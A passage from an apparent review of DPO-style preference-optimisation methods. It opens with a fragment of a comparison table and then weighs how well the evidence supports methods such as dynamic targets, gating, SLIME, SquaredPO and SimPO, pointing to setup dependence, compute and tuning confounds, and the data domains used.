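| Dynamic target | – | – | – | – |
| Uncertainty-normalised margin | – | – | – | – |
| Fresh pairs every round | – | – | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Masked bad steps | Does not arise | – | – | – |

Several of the methods with dashes in their rows improved benchmark scores. A developer may care most about those scores, but they don't show which failure a method prevented.

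Dynamic targets have the broadest support across models, with gains on all four. Comparisons with SimPO depend heavily on the setup. Sun and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and found that SimPO did much better than DPO on Llama and Mistral. Afanasyev and Iov started from pretrained models and used the original UltraFeedback answers, and their SimPO-trained Gemma model lost nearly all its wins on Arena-Hard. Beating SimPO in one of these settings is therefore weak evidence that a method would beat it in the other.

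Gating and dynamic targets add too little computation to explain their gains. Uncertainty-normalised margins may add enough to matter, so a fair test would give DPO a similar amount of computation for further training or fresh samples. Tuning could also affect the comparisons, because $\beta$ and the stopping point strongly influence DPO's results, yet the experiments with gating, SLIME and SquaredPO each compared the new method with DPO at a single value of $\beta$.

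The experiments with gating, SLIME, SquaredPO and dynamic targets also used chat or summarisation data, where displacement is often harmless. In mathematics, the evidence for the NLL term is much stronger than the evidence for any of these newer methods.
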